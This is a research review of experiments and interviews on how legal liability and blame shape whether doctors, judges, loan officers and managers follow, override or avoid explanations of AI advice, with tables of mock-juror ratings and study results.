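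The AI in this model gives a recommendation without reasons, but an explanation could plausibly make the recommendation stronger evidence. Suppose that, for the doctor who was 70% sure of the standard treatment, a record of the AI's reasons halved her liability for following nonstandard advice. The total cost of consulting would fall from 36 to 29, just below the 30 for standard treatment, so she would consult the AI. The same kind of record would make consulting riskier for a doctor set on nonstandard treatment, because the AI might give good reasons for the standard treatment.

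## How jurors and experts judge people who follow or override AI

Whether defensive decisions make sense depends on how jurors and medical experts would judge the doctor. In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) expect liability to influence doctors, the hospitals that adopt AI tools and the tools' developers. Their 2019 analysis, described in the previous section, predicted that the law would protect doctors who kept to standard care.

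Too few real cases exist to test the prediction, so researchers describe an invented case to members of the public or to doctors and ask them to judge it.

### The chemotherapy experiments

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues turned the ovarian-cancer example from the previous section into an experiment. American adults read about a doctor whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend doses. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, where a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

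*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts have no lay juries for malpractice and usually rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings.

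| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

Every group rated the doctor who rejected standard advice lowest, and significantly lower than the doctor who accepted it. Among German adults, however, the lowest rating was not clearly below that of either doctor who received nonstandard advice.

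The prediction fails in the last two rows. If standard care protected doctors, a doctor who rejected the nonstandard dose should have scored much higher than one who accepted it. In 2020 the doctor who rejected it scored about half a point lower, and in the three later groups the difference could be due to chance.

Tacconelli and colleagues call judgments of accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice statistically equivalent. Their test counts differences of less than half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the American adults, that is about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice. The confidence intervals are more informative. Among American adults, the true difference probably lies between 0.14 points in favour of rejecting nonstandard advice and 0.41 in favour of accepting it. Among German doctors, it could be as much as 0.75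 in favour of accepting. Standard care therefore seems to offer little protection once an AI has recommended something else, but German doctors might still judge a doctor who rejected the advice somewhat more harshly than one who accepted it.

On average, the AI's support raised a doctor's score more than following normal practice did. In the 2020 experiment, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. The AI's support added the same 1.22 points for the nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended the dose given. Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both". Most participants seem to have considered both factors rather than splitting into two camps with opposite views, since 77% rated both as at least moderately important.

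The American adults in 2023 showed the same pattern, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points and standard care 0.29. Tobia and colleagues had expected the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as AI became more common, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size. The two experiments used different survey companies, so attitudes may not have changed. Either way, the 2020 figures are an unreliable guide to how strongly jurors would react today.

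Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German doctors also "follow both". The evidence for this is weak, because standard care had no statistically significant effect on the doctors' ratings. The simpler rule that a doctor should accept the AI's advice fits the ratings about as well. The doctors worked at four university hospitals and may have had less experience of lawsuits than court-appointed experts. They were more lenient than the American public, rating decisions 0.67 points higher on average.

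These ratings suggest that when the AI recommends standard care, overriding right advice (b in the previous section's formula) is riskier than following wrong advice (a), and that the two risks are similar when it recommends nonstandard care. If the risks are equal, liability gives a doctor no reason to reject an unusual dose that she thinks is probably right. But the ratings measure reasonableness, not verdicts, so they can't give actual values for a and b.

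### Missing what the AI found

Neither chemotherapy experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so neither can show whether AI raises or lowers the overall risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment that included such a doctor, published by Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 American adults judged two radiologists, one who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one who had missed cancer in a patient's chest.

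Without AI, 56% of participants sided with the stroke patient. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, an AI that had found the abnormality raised the share from 65.2% to 78.7%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore hurt radiologists, but making the same mistake as the AI did not significantly reduce the share siding with the patient in either case.

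Jurors may not realise how often a radiologist is right to dismiss an alarm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 18 of these along with 49 healthy scans. Its false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, is 49 out of 67, so a radiologist who dismissed every alarm without looking at the scans would be right 73% of the time. But a lawsuit follows only if the alarm was real, so jurors see only the cases where dismissing it was a mistake.

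The AI in this example clears the other 933 scans, including two with a bleed. Its false omission rate, the share of all-clears that are wrong, is about 0.2%. In the case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when Bernstein and colleagues gave participants the false omission rate. According to Bernstein, participants who learned the AI's error rates were also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it.

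Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to believe "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" until they see its error rates. This makes sense for a radiologist who dismissed an alarm, because evidence that the AI is fallible may help her. It makes less sense for one who missed the same bleed as the AI. Frequent AI mistakes would be a poor excuse for her, and a very low false omission rate would be a better one, because a bleed that such a reliable system missed was probably hard to see.

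### Reading the scan twice

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same research group later kept the AI's advice constant and varied how the radiologist used it. The 282 participants read a similar case in which the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding dangerous and suffered permanent brain damage. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other.

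In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading group. The difference is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 11. The lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the 2025 experiment. A second reading may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, although comparisons between experiments are rough.

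AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that the second reading may have helped because it showed visible deliberation instead of passive deference to the AI. The experiment did not test this, and deference is an odd description because the radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions. People may just have thought that two readings were more careful than one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result, so a single early reading followed by a quick check might have worked as well. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

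The hypothetical radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so a double reading can make an error look more forgivable without preventing it. A hospital that introduced double readings for legal protection would pay for the extra time and would need separate evidence that they helped patients. Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests as a result.

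### Reward for following or penalty for overriding

In all these experiments, people judged professionals who overrode right advice at least nearly as harshly as those who followed wrong advice. The results don't establish whether following AI advice protects professionals, overriding it harms them, or both. This matters to a doctor deciding whether to use AI at all. She has little to lose by consulting it if following its advice protects her and overriding it brings no extra penalty, but every consultation adds risk if overriding is penalized and following gives no protection.

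Studies of older computer aids have produced different results. Lowe and colleagues (2002) asked actual jurors to assess an invented lawsuit over a failed audit. When a decision aid was highly reliable, jurors placed more blame on an auditor who overrode it than on one who had no aid, and less on an auditor who relied on it, even though the aid turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to the blame.

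In a second experiment in *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates judged cases with bad outcomes. They assigned less fault to doctors who had followed a computer aid than to doctors who had no aid, and they faulted doctors who had defied the aid about as much as those who had none. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates but accurately predicted the undergraduates' judgments, which suggests that future doctors can sometimes estimate public blame quite well.

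The table shows how people judged professionals who used an aid or AI, compared with those who had none.

| Experiment | Agreed with wrong advice | Overrode right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues, reliable aid | Less blame | More blame |
| Lowe and colleagues, unreliable aid | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
| *Physician evaluation following medical errors* | Less blame | About the same |
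| Bernstein and colleagues | No significant difference | More blame |

The differences may come from how reliable people thought each system was. Lowe and colleagues varied reliability directly and found that it mattered a great deal. People in 2025 may also have expected more from AI than students did from a computer aid in 2006. If perceived reliability explains the differences, error rates should matter in real cases, and a doctor who overrides a system with a poor record should face less liability risk.

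Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, used a more realistic method, sending a filmed trial on DVD to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. In the trial, a doctor decided whether to operate for suspected appendicitis, with or without a decision aid. Using the aid did not affect whether people thought the doctor had met the standard of care. Their verdicts depended more on whether the decision fitted the symptoms. But among people who found the doctor liable, those who had seen the doctor defy the aid wanted a harsher punishment than those who had seen the doctor follow it.

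This aid was the Alvarado score, an interpretable model that adds up points for signs of appendicitis. That may be why it had so little effect on the verdicts. Someone who already knows the patient's symptoms learns little from the total, while a black box's recommendation might look like independent evidence. However, the researchers did not compare the two kinds of model. In an earlier conference report, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), doctors who ignored a high score were also significantly more likely to be found liable. The later journal article does not report that effect, so the result on punishment is safer to rely on.

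### When the explanation itself varies

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested whether an AI's reasons affect blame, which none of the experiments above was designed to do. It ran three experiments with 1,153 Americans. In the first, a company's AI rejects Taylor, a junior software developer. One group read that the AI gave no reason, another that it cited her lack of experience, and a third that it cited her being a woman. In the other two experiments, a hospital's AI gives Taylor low priority in the emergency room. She waits eight hours and then either receives medication or dies.

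An ordinary explanation had no overall effect on how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the organisation using it. The discriminatory explanation raised blame most for the developer, less for the organisation and barely at all for the AI. In the hospital cases, blame of the organisation depended more on whether Taylor died than on the explanation.

These results suggest that merely providing an explanation does not make it easier to hold people responsible for an AI's mistakes, although some legal scholars and ethicists hope it will. Blame depended on whether the explanation revealed wrongdoing. An organisation might therefore prefer an AI that gave no reasons, since people did not blame it more when reasons were missing, but a lender would still have the duty, described earlier, to explain refusals.

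The experiments by Lima and colleagues provide much less evidence about individual professionals, because the AI made the decision alone and no doctor or manager read its explanation and chose what to do. They therefore did not test the main legal prediction, that a visible flaw in an explanation makes following wrong advice harder to defend. Researchers could test it by having two groups read about the same harmful dose recommended by an AI, one with a sensible reason and the other with a reason that contradicts the patient's record, and asking each group whether the doctor should have accepted the recommendation. A third group given no explanation would show whether a sensible reason also protects the doctor.

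Lima and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's user less when the machine explained its mistake. They found no such reduction in their own experiments, but the users in those experiments were organisations, and people may judge an organisation that installed the AI differently from a person working with it.

### Blame for the AI has to go somewhere

Participants in Lima and colleagues' experiments also differed sharply over whether an AI can deserve blame. An AI can't be a defendant in a lawsuit, so a juror who blames it must assign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans two cases each, from a set that included a leaked manuscript and an AI that deleted business data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company providing the AI, the AI's user and the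 AI. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault and divided the fault again.

About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One of them assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When dividing the fault without the AI, this participant cut the company's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%. The company's share would have been 55% if it had absorbed the AI's. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the change would lower the compensation owed for $100,000 in losses from $90,000 to $75,000.

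In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on all of the AI's share when the AI was removed, and the victim's or user's share rose. Much of this was only rescaling, because removing the AI and keeping the other shares in proportion also raises the victim's and user's shares. Blame moved away from the company by more than rescaling would explain in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

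The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some participants may simply have changed their minds on a second reading. The users in these cases were also people working with generative AI, not professionals who owed a patient a duty of care. The experiment still suggests a risk for doctors, because jurors who first blame the AI may shift that blame to the doctor, who is often the person most closely involved, rather than to the AI's maker.

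### From mock jurors to lawsuits

All these studies simplify real lawsuits. Most participants read a short description (a vignette) and answered alone within minutes, whereas a real jury hears days of evidence and then deliberates. Deliberation could correct hasty judgements, but deciding as a jury can also magnify differences between groups of individuals. In the double-reading experiment, 74.7% of individuals in one group and 52.9% in another sided with the patient. If 12 jurors came at random from each group, most jurors would initially side with the patient about 94% of the time in the first group and about 47% of the time in the second. Real juries do not always follow their first majority, so these figures illustrate the possible effect and do not predict verdicts.

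The lack of expert testimony is a more serious omission. In an American malpractice trial, each side normally calls an expert to explain what a competent doctor would have done. Participants in the chemotherapy experiments had to guess this, and may have treated the AI's advice as the nearest thing to an expert opinion. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that lay people might defer to experts who favour AI. Testimony could equally reduce the AI's influence, for example if an expert explained that most of its alarms were false. The German doctors could draw on their own expertise, which partly addresses the problem, but they judged the same short case without hearing from anyone else.

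The chemotherapy experiments also measured blame only after the treatment had harmed the patient. A doctor choosing a dose has to consider how likely each option is to cause harm. Suppose that, after harm, people would judge her equally harshly whether she had accepted or rejected the AI's nonstandard dose, but that dose would harm 5 patients in 100 and the standard dose 10. Accepting the advice would then halve her risk of liability as well as the patient's risk of harm. If the AI's dose were instead the more dangerous one, she would have a legal reason to reject it.

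Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but jurors' opinions still matter because lawyers and insurers negotiate partly on what they expect a jury to do. If they come to believe that jurors punish radiologists for contradicting a correct AI, patients with such cases can demand larger settlements even if no such case reaches a verdict. Researchers can rarely check whether this has happened because settlements are usually confidential.

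## What decision-makers do when an explanation could expose them

Jurors' views affect a doctor's decisions only if she anticipates them. A professional who worries about what an AI's explanation could reveal, or how it would look afterwards, can protect herself by rejecting the AI's advice, following it, or avoiding reading the explanation. She may fear courts and regulators, want to avoid blame from managers, colleagues or the public, or feel morally uneasy about her own conduct. Researchers have studied blame and conscience far more than legal fear.

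Avoiding the explanation has the best experimental support, because one large experiment varied both people's reason to avoid it and what it would have shown them. Evidence that people follow advice to protect themselves comes from more varied settings, including real courts, but researchers had to infer their motives. The evidence for defensive rejection consists mainly of interviews with ten doctors.

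### Avoiding the explanation

In the loan experiment mentioned earlier, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) asked people online to act as loan officers for a private American lender. Chan registered the design in advance and planned for 2,500 participants. Each considered two real borrowers, both unemployed. An AI had rated one a low risk and the other a high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve a $10,000 loan for the low-risk borrower only, or override it and approve both. The lender would carry out the decisions of randomly drawn participants.

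Half the participants were to get a fixed bonus of $0.50, and the other half were to get $1 only if the borrower repaid. Most could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, which was produced with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. One version of the explanation covered only the borrower's finances, and another also showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk.

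According to *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. A repayment bonus made participants more likely to see the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Chan also reports the rise in avoidance as a 19.5% increase, which implies it went from about 45% to 54%.

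Reading the explanation could change the decision. When it showed that race and gender had counted against the high-risk borrower, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to approve both loans (roughly 26%, up from 18%). The result held when Chan accounted for how accurate participants thought the AI was, so they seem to have objected on moral grounds to its use of race and gender.

People with a repayment bonus had a reason not to read the AI's explanation. If they read that the AI had penalised a borrower for her race, they had to lend against their own interest or knowingly profit from the penalty. They could avoid that choice by following the AI without reading the explanation, which Chan calls willful ignorance.

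The gap between the two bonus groups may also have arisen because people who want a bonus skip any text that won't help them earn it. To test this, Chan replaced race and gender in some borrowers' profiles with a trivial detail, whether the phone number was odd or even, and the gap almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial. If participants had only been skipping unhelpful text, they would have skipped these explanations just as often, so the gap seems to come from what they expected to learn.

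Willful ignorance accounts for only part of the avoidance. About 45% of people with a fixed bonus, whose pay didn't depend on the answer, also skipped the explanation. A second experiment suggests that many people don't see what an explanation is for. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that the AI rated high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Then they learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the rating, the rating was probably wrong. But the amount people would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when a short tutorial explained this logic.

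Chan's main experiment measured moral discomfort and is not yet evidence about legal liability, because the participants were anonymous, had at most a dollar at stake and could not be sued. The explanation threatened their self-image, and avoiding it may protect self-image better than it protects a reputation. In another part of the study, participants could pay one cent to cut a decision-maker's bonus by a dollar. They imposed penalties worth 13.3% of earnings on decision-makers with a repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

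Fear of legal liability might lead a real loan officer to open the explanation, because her employer has to give rejected applicants accurate reasons anyway and a log showing that she declined to look could be embarrassing. A doctor's position is different because an explanation of a drug dose is more likely to reveal a clinical mistake than an injustice. If she never opens it, she can be accused of not checking, but not of ignoring a warning she read. No experiment has tested which accusation worries doctors more.

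### Following the advice for cover

The best evidence from real decisions comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. Judges could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, which the algorithm calculated the same way before and after.

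Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, whose cases carried no such recommendation. Some of that increase came from the predictions. The policy also required judges to consider them, and Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, although a prediction could have given judges almost no new information about them.

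Albright infers that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. "Liability" here means blame, since American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings. The data fit this interpretation but don't prove it. Judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of what lawmakers wanted, or found it an easy default. In another version of the abstract, Albright writes more broadly that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

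Even if the judges wanted protection from blame, they may have agreed with the advice they followed. A judge might believe that a defendant should go free but require money bail because she fears bad press. A lenient recommendation lets her do what she already thought was right. In that case, the algorithm would have reduced defensive decision-making.

Employees may also need protection from their managers. ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, in which decision-makers could keep an AI's recommendation or use their own judgement, and managers then set their bonuses. According to TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, the managers gave smaller bonuses to people who overrode the AI, even when overriding took more effort and led to a better decision.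 In that respect they were harsher than the mock jurors described earlier, who judged overrides that had ended in harm. The researchers conclude that fear of punishment makes employees follow AI advice against their better judgement. That would be defensive acceptance motivated by the threat of a smaller bonus rather than a lawsuit.

However, an AI may be a poor scapegoat. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast sales of walking frames. The researchers gave each manager a deliberately bad forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI. Managers whose final forecast was more than 10% off would have to justify themselves in writing to a board that doubted their competence. Some could avoid this by leaving the adviser's forecast unchanged. The table shows how far managers changed the forecast on average, and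 how far their final forecasts were from actual sales.

| Adviser | Could the manager avoid blame by not changing the forecast? | Average change | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers changed the human expert's bad forecast less when leaving it alone protected them, but they did not do this with the AI's forecast. The exception was managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI, who the researchers say saw it as socially competent. When the AI could take the blame, these managers changed its forecast by 4.48%, while managers who felt less comfortable changed it by 6.85%.

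The experiment measured blame avoidance, but managers who avoided blame also avoided having to write at least 200 characters. The groups were small, with 33 managers in the last row of the table. The difference between the human and the AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Managers also rated the AI after making their forecasts, so those who had left its forecast unchanged may have rated it more favorably to justify that choice.

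*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) offers a reason why relying on an AI might give less protection from blame than relying on a person. British participants imagined being a new consultant who had relied on either an AI tool or a senior analyst for a report that the client then criticised. They felt more regret if they had used the AI, partly because they blamed technology less than they would have blamed a person. The extra regret was smaller when colleagues or managers normally used AI, which suggests that an AI gives more protection once using it is normal. The study measured regret, which is closer to blame avoidance than to legal fear, and participants did not make the choice themselves.

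Having to justify a decision to outsiders can also make an algorithm more attractive. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others had to report it on a business loan application, where somebody else would examine it. Participants made an estimate, saw one from a human estate agent or an algorithm, and then made a final estimate.

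People who knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy gave the algorithm more weight for the loan application than for the sale. The researchers suggest that an algorithm looks objective to an outside reader. In a follow-up experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate did. This looks like a mild form of following advice to protect oneself from blame.

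Some participants also learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. When they were deciding whether to sell, this increased their reliance on both the human and the algorithm. When they were applying for a loan, it still increased reliance on the human but had less effect on reliance on the algorithm. People who expect scrutiny may notice the admitted errors more than the high accuracy. If so, the accuracy figures that the FDA wants makers of medical software to disclose might do little to make doctors more willing to follow the software. However, this extrapolates far from a study of house prices, and the two decisions differed in more than accountability, because a loan applicant also has an interest in a high valuation.

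People who aren't afraid of blame may also follow AI because they feel less responsible. In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors, and the accountability for errors that they assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points. Matschak and colleagues linked a similar shift of responsibility to over-reliance in the car-price experiment. Unlike people who follow AI for cover, these managers seem to have worried too little about being held responsible. Both groups would accept more wrong advice, but the threat of liability might make careless managers check more and frightened ones check less.

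### Rejecting the advice

The only study here that examined legal fear among professionals is Mansi and Riedl's interview study. Ten doctors, many still in specialist training, imagined choosing a drug dose in a large hospital, using a mock-up of a patient record with an AI recommendation and an explanation. The interviewers asked what would make the doctors confident and what mistakes they expected. They deliberately did not ask about the law, but the doctors brought it up themselves.

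Most of the doctors said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with what they would have done, because following it might increase their liability. This is the clearest report of defensive rejection from practising doctors. But they were predicting how they would behave with an imaginary system, and their comments also suggest that they distrusted the AI itself. One would defer to "what I've reliably been using". Another saw no danger in rejecting bad options from the AI, calling it "no harm no foul". This confidence may be misplaced, because mock jurors harshly judged radiologists who contradicted a correct AI.

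Nine of the ten doctors said they would read the patient summary first, then consult a standard medical algorithm, and look at the AI's recommendation last. Used this way, the AI can confirm a decision but has little chance to change it. The doctors also had an established way to protect themselves when prescribing something unusual, which was to consult a specialist and record the consultation. One reported being "much more comfortable prescribing the medication" after recording a specialist's opinion. The doctors did not know whether an AI's opinion would protect them in the same way.

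The explanation itself could create legal worries. One doctor imagined rejecting a recommendation because it did not match guidelines, then having a lawyer ask why, which guidelines, and how well the doctor knew them. The more specific the recorded reasons, the more of these questions a lawyer can ask. Another doctor said that if the AI's reasoning left out a known risk of the drug, that would be a "huge red flag" about everything else on the screen. The doctors treated the explanation, the recommendation, the patient's record and the reference material as one body of evidence, so a flaw in the explanation could lead them to reject a sound recommendation.

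Having to record a decision could also push doctors to accept a recommendation. Aschauer and colleagues cite research in which forecasters made fewer and smaller changes to a recommended forecast when they had to explain the changes in writing. If a hospital requires written reasons only for overrides, its doctors might therefore override less often, even when an override is justified.

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the closest experiment with doctors. Ninety-six licensed Chinese physicians diagnosed ten written cases and could change each answer after seeing a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. One group read that they bore full responsibility for the outcome, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group, under what the researchers call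 dynamic responsibility, got reminders about accountability when they disagreed with the AI. A control group got no statement about responsibility.

| Responsibility | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | Lower | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | Lower | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | Higher | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | Higher | 71.7% | 0.040 |

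Doctors with full responsibility agreed with the AI less than doctors who shared responsibility, and their diagnoses were more accurate. They may therefore have been more careful, rather than rejecting the AI's advice to protect themselves. Full responsibility made no clear difference compared with the control group, perhaps because doctors assume they are fully responsible unless told otherwise.

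The success of the dynamic version is encouraging but hard to interpret. A reminder at the moment of disagreement may work by making doctors think again, as cognitive forcing functions do, regardless of its message about responsibility. Each group had only 24 doctors, and the experiment did not measure how responsible they felt. Because none of them faced real consequences, it tested the effect of assigning responsibility rather than the effect of legal fear.

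### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to vary both the explanation and legal liability and then measure whether people accept the advice. Several come close:

| Experiment | Explanation or information | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Chan | Offered, shown or withheld, with different contents | Bonus fixed or tied to repayment |
| Aghazadeh and colleagues | Accuracy rate shown or not | Private decision or report to a lender |
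| Matschak and colleagues | Feature list shown or not | Not varied |
| Liu and Wu | Reasons always shown | Doctor's share of responsibility |

Some surveys ask professionals to choose between hypothetical AI systems that differ in several features, which could include both explanations and liability rules. But a doctor's preference for one system does not show whether the doctor would follow its advice about a particular patient.

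In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), online workers used advice from an AI to judge whether reviews were fake. Some saw an explanation with the advice and some did not, and the researchers varied how much money the workers felt they could lose. With more at stake, workers used the advice more appropriately whether or not they saw an explanation, and they rejected wrong advice more often.

This result doesn't necessarily mean that liability would improve decisions too, because if both kinds of mistake cost a worker the same, the best way to protect the money is to be right. A fair test of liability would have to penalise the two kinds of mistake unequally, since defensive behaviour benefits the worker only when liability is out of proportion to harm.

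In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) varied how specific a specialist's explanation was and whether the specialist was a person or a computer system. When explanations were less specific, auditors' judgements suggested an aversion to the system. American regulators inspect auditors' work and regularly criticise how they use specialists, so auditors have good reason to worry about evidence they can't defend. But the experiment did not vary the risk of inspection, so the auditors may have found vague explanations unconvincing rather than worried about defending them.

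Liu and Wu suggest studying how transparency and responsibility interact, and ask whether doctors would need stronger reminders of their responsibility with a black-box AI than with a transparent one.

A trial now under way, which runs until December 2027, will answer part of the question. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan two experiments, each with about 400 people forecasting product demand. The first varies what participants know about the AI's development, training data and reliability, and whether they or an outside team are responsible for its errors. The second separates liability, meaning who bears the blame, from whether anyone monitors the AI's performance and whether users can challenge its output. Both measure the weight of advice. The registered plan does not mention explanations of individual forecasts. If the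 researchers added them for a random half of participants in the second experiment, they could measure how blame changes the effect of an explanation, although the blame would still come from an experimenter, not a court.
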